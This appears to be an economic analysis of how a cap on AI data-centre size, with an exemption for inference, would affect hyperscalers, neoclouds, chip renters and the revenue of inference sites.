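A developer that trains and serves models on the same chips might do better to build 10 MW facilities and stay free to use the chips for both, if it could find enough land and grid connections. Under a 100 MW cap, few providers would apply for an exemption just to save money, but some would do so to keep a campus they had already built.

### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and providers that rent

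A hyperscaler could absorb any of these costs. The highest estimate for a 10 MW cap is $3.6 billion a year for every 5 GW of AI capacity. AWS's annualized operating income is $71 billion, though an unknown part of that comes from ordinary cloud services, which are probably more profitable than renting out AI chips. Microsoft's cloud gross margin has fallen to 65 percent, partly because of its investment in AI.

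Hyperscalers also have experience with moderate-sized sites, not just very large campuses. Between April and June, Microsoft added 31 data centers on five continents and about a gigawatt of capacity. If those data centers account for the whole gigawatt, they average about 32 MW, the size beyond which Amazon once chose not to build. Some of them may share a campus, so a cap could still affect them.

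If demand for an exempt service was lower than expected, a hyperscaler could cut its losses early. Hood told investors that about two-thirds of Microsoft's capital spending goes on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, which it can order late and buy more slowly if demand changes. Microsoft can also use spare capacity for its own software. Google has less room to cut back than its cash would suggest, because Fitzgerald reports that it has already committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

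Neoclouds are much less able to absorb the extra cost. If CoreWeave had to run its 1.5 GW at 10 MW sites, it would spend an extra $435 million to $1.1 billion a year, equivalent to a rise of one to two percentage points in the interest rate on all its debt. It couldn't easily raise prices to cover this, because its customers have already agreed prices for a $132.5 billion backlog.

Delay is the bigger danger. In June CoreWeave had contracts for 3.7 GW of power, of which 2.2 GW was not yet active. A cap that delayed all 2.2 GW for a year would postpone about $18 billion of sales, based on the company's second-quarter revenue per megawatt, while interest on its existing debt continued. A lender whose loan depends on a customer contract would also want to know whether the cap let the customer cancel it.

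A neocloud that leases a whole campus to one AI developer gains little from an inference exemption if the developer wants to train there. It could seek inference customers instead, but the building may not suit them. Loizeau (2026), in *Building AI data centres at half the cost*, finds that neoclouds spend roughly half as much capital per megawatt as conventional cloud facilities, partly by leaving out backup power. A hospital's voice service can't wait out a power cut as a training run can, and Loizeau expects time-critical inference to require retrofits. Turner & Townsend, however, found that AI sites cost slightly more than conventional ones, so the saving Loizeau reports may be typical only of the leanest designs.

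Conventional sites above 20 MW cost about $10.3 million per megawatt, so building for half that would save about $5 million per megawatt. If restoring full backup used up the entire saving, it would add about $670,000 per megawatt a year, nearly as much as the highest estimate for a 10 MW cap. A neocloud with several sites could avoid some of this cost by sending customers' requests to its other sites during an outage.

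Small inference providers that rent chips own no buildings or chips that could lose value under a cap, but their rent might rise by 3 to 8 percent if owners passed on the full added cost of building at 10 MW. Rivals that rent would face the same increase, so providers could pass most of it on to customers. This would be harder for a small provider competing with a hyperscaler that owns its chips, because the hyperscaler could accept a thinner margin for years.

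AI developers have the opposite problem to neoclouds. An inference exemption would protect their ability to serve models, but it would not cover the training that produces those models.

### Scarcity could make owners richer

A cap may raise profits for companies that already own capacity. Microsoft's Hood said in July that customers wanted more capacity than the company could supply, and that this was visible in spot prices, the rates for chips rented at short notice. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers were taking up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

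In a market this short of chips, the price depends on what customers will pay for the last available hour of chip time, so higher building costs alone would reduce owners' profits rather than raise the price. The price would rise if the cap also slowed construction, which is likely while thousands of projects compete for small plots and connections.

If the price of inference rose by 10 percent, a site earning $24 million per megawatt a year would gain $2.4 million per megawatt, more than three times the highest extra cost of a 10 MW cap. A 3 percent rise would cover that cost. The whole gain would come from customers. After a 10 percent rise, a company that had spent $10 million a year on inference would pay $11 million for the same amount, or use less.

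Owners of exempt or grandfathered sites would gain most, since they would receive the higher price without paying the extra cost of building small sites. Neoclouds with long contracts could not charge that price until the contracts ended. Small providers would pay more for chips immediately, and any that had promised customers a fixed price per token could lose money until they raised it. High industry-wide profits would therefore be weak evidence that a cap had low economic costs.

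### Whether revenue would last without new models

Supporters of an exemption can point out that most customers want to get tasks done, and existing models can already do many of them. Critics reply that customers pay for inference because the models keep improving, so sales would decline if training slowed.

Leading models lose their place quickly. OpenAI, for example, replaced GPT-6 Astra within months. Switching between models is also getting easier. Microsoft reports that the number of its customers building with models from several providers has grown fivefold since the start of the year, and it designs its own products so that any model can be swapped for another. A developer that stopped improving while its rivals continued could lose much of its business within a year or two.

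But a worldwide cap would slow down every developer, so an old model would lose fewer customers to newer, better ones. If only one country adopted the cap, its developers would face foreign rivals with no such limit, and the critics' case would be much stronger. Even then, a cloud company could serve a foreign model on its exempt sites if the owner licensed it or had released the weights.

Some evidence suggests that older and smaller models remain useful. Amazon was still serving Claude 3 Haiku in January 2026, when Martin and Dogar found signs of queues for it. Microsoft says its small model MAI-Code-1-Flash matches GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. Jassy predicts that within two to three years, six to eight models could each handle at least 95 percent of workloads (Millward 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). He has an interest in saying so, because Amazon sells access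 to many competing models. But if he is right, a pause in training after that point would leave most present uses intact.

Falling token prices need not make a site unprofitable either. Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, grew almost sevenfold in a year, while the total number of tokens it processed grew almost 17-fold, according to 鲍. If all customers' spending rose as fast as the Fortune 500's, the average price of a token fell by about 60 percent. Some of that drop comes from customers choosing cheaper models.

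A site's revenue depends on the number of tokens as well as their price:

revenue per megawatt = price per token × tokens sold per megawatt

Microsoft has quadrupled the output of its Copilot systems since the start of the year by improving chips, systems and software. If a site quadrupled its output and sold all of it at 40 percent of the old price, its revenue would rise by 60 percent. Serving software can improve without a new model, so output could keep rising under an exemption for some time. The extra tokens would add to profits only while customers wanted them.

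The critics' best argument concerns that demand. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, from a yearly rate of $184 billion. Two years of 40 percent growth would take it to $361 billion. If AWS grew by only 15 percent a year because models had stopped improving and customers found fewer new uses, it would reach $243 billion. The gap of nearly $120 billion a year is far larger than the extra cost of small sites. Even at the highest estimate of that cost, a 10 MW cap would have to apply to more than 160 GW to cost as much. AWS sells much besides AI, so the comparison is a rough indication of scale, not a forecast.

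A cap would slow training but not stop it. A 100 MW site can complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about eight months, and a 10 MW site can complete one of 10^26 in the same time. Developers could keep releasing improved models and serve them from exempt campuses. Sales growth would probably fall much more under a 10 MW cap than under a 100 MW cap, especially if the law also stopped developers from combining sites.

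Slower training would save developers money too. A company that could no longer spend billions on a larger model each year might earn more from its existing one for a while, as long as its rivals faced the same limit. Its investors might still be disappointed, because they invested expecting growth.

Whether the owner of an inference site would stay profitable depends on the starting price. If stale models reduced revenue by 20 percent a year, a site that began at $24 million per megawatt a year would average $14.8 million over six years, enough to cover even the most expensive exemption. A site that began at $9.8 million, the highest annual rate CoreWeave could have earned in the third quarter, would average $6.0 million and lose money under any rule. Long contracts would delay that loss, but only if customers could keep paying. About a third of Microsoft's contracted revenue depends on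 OpenAI, whose sales depend on its next models.
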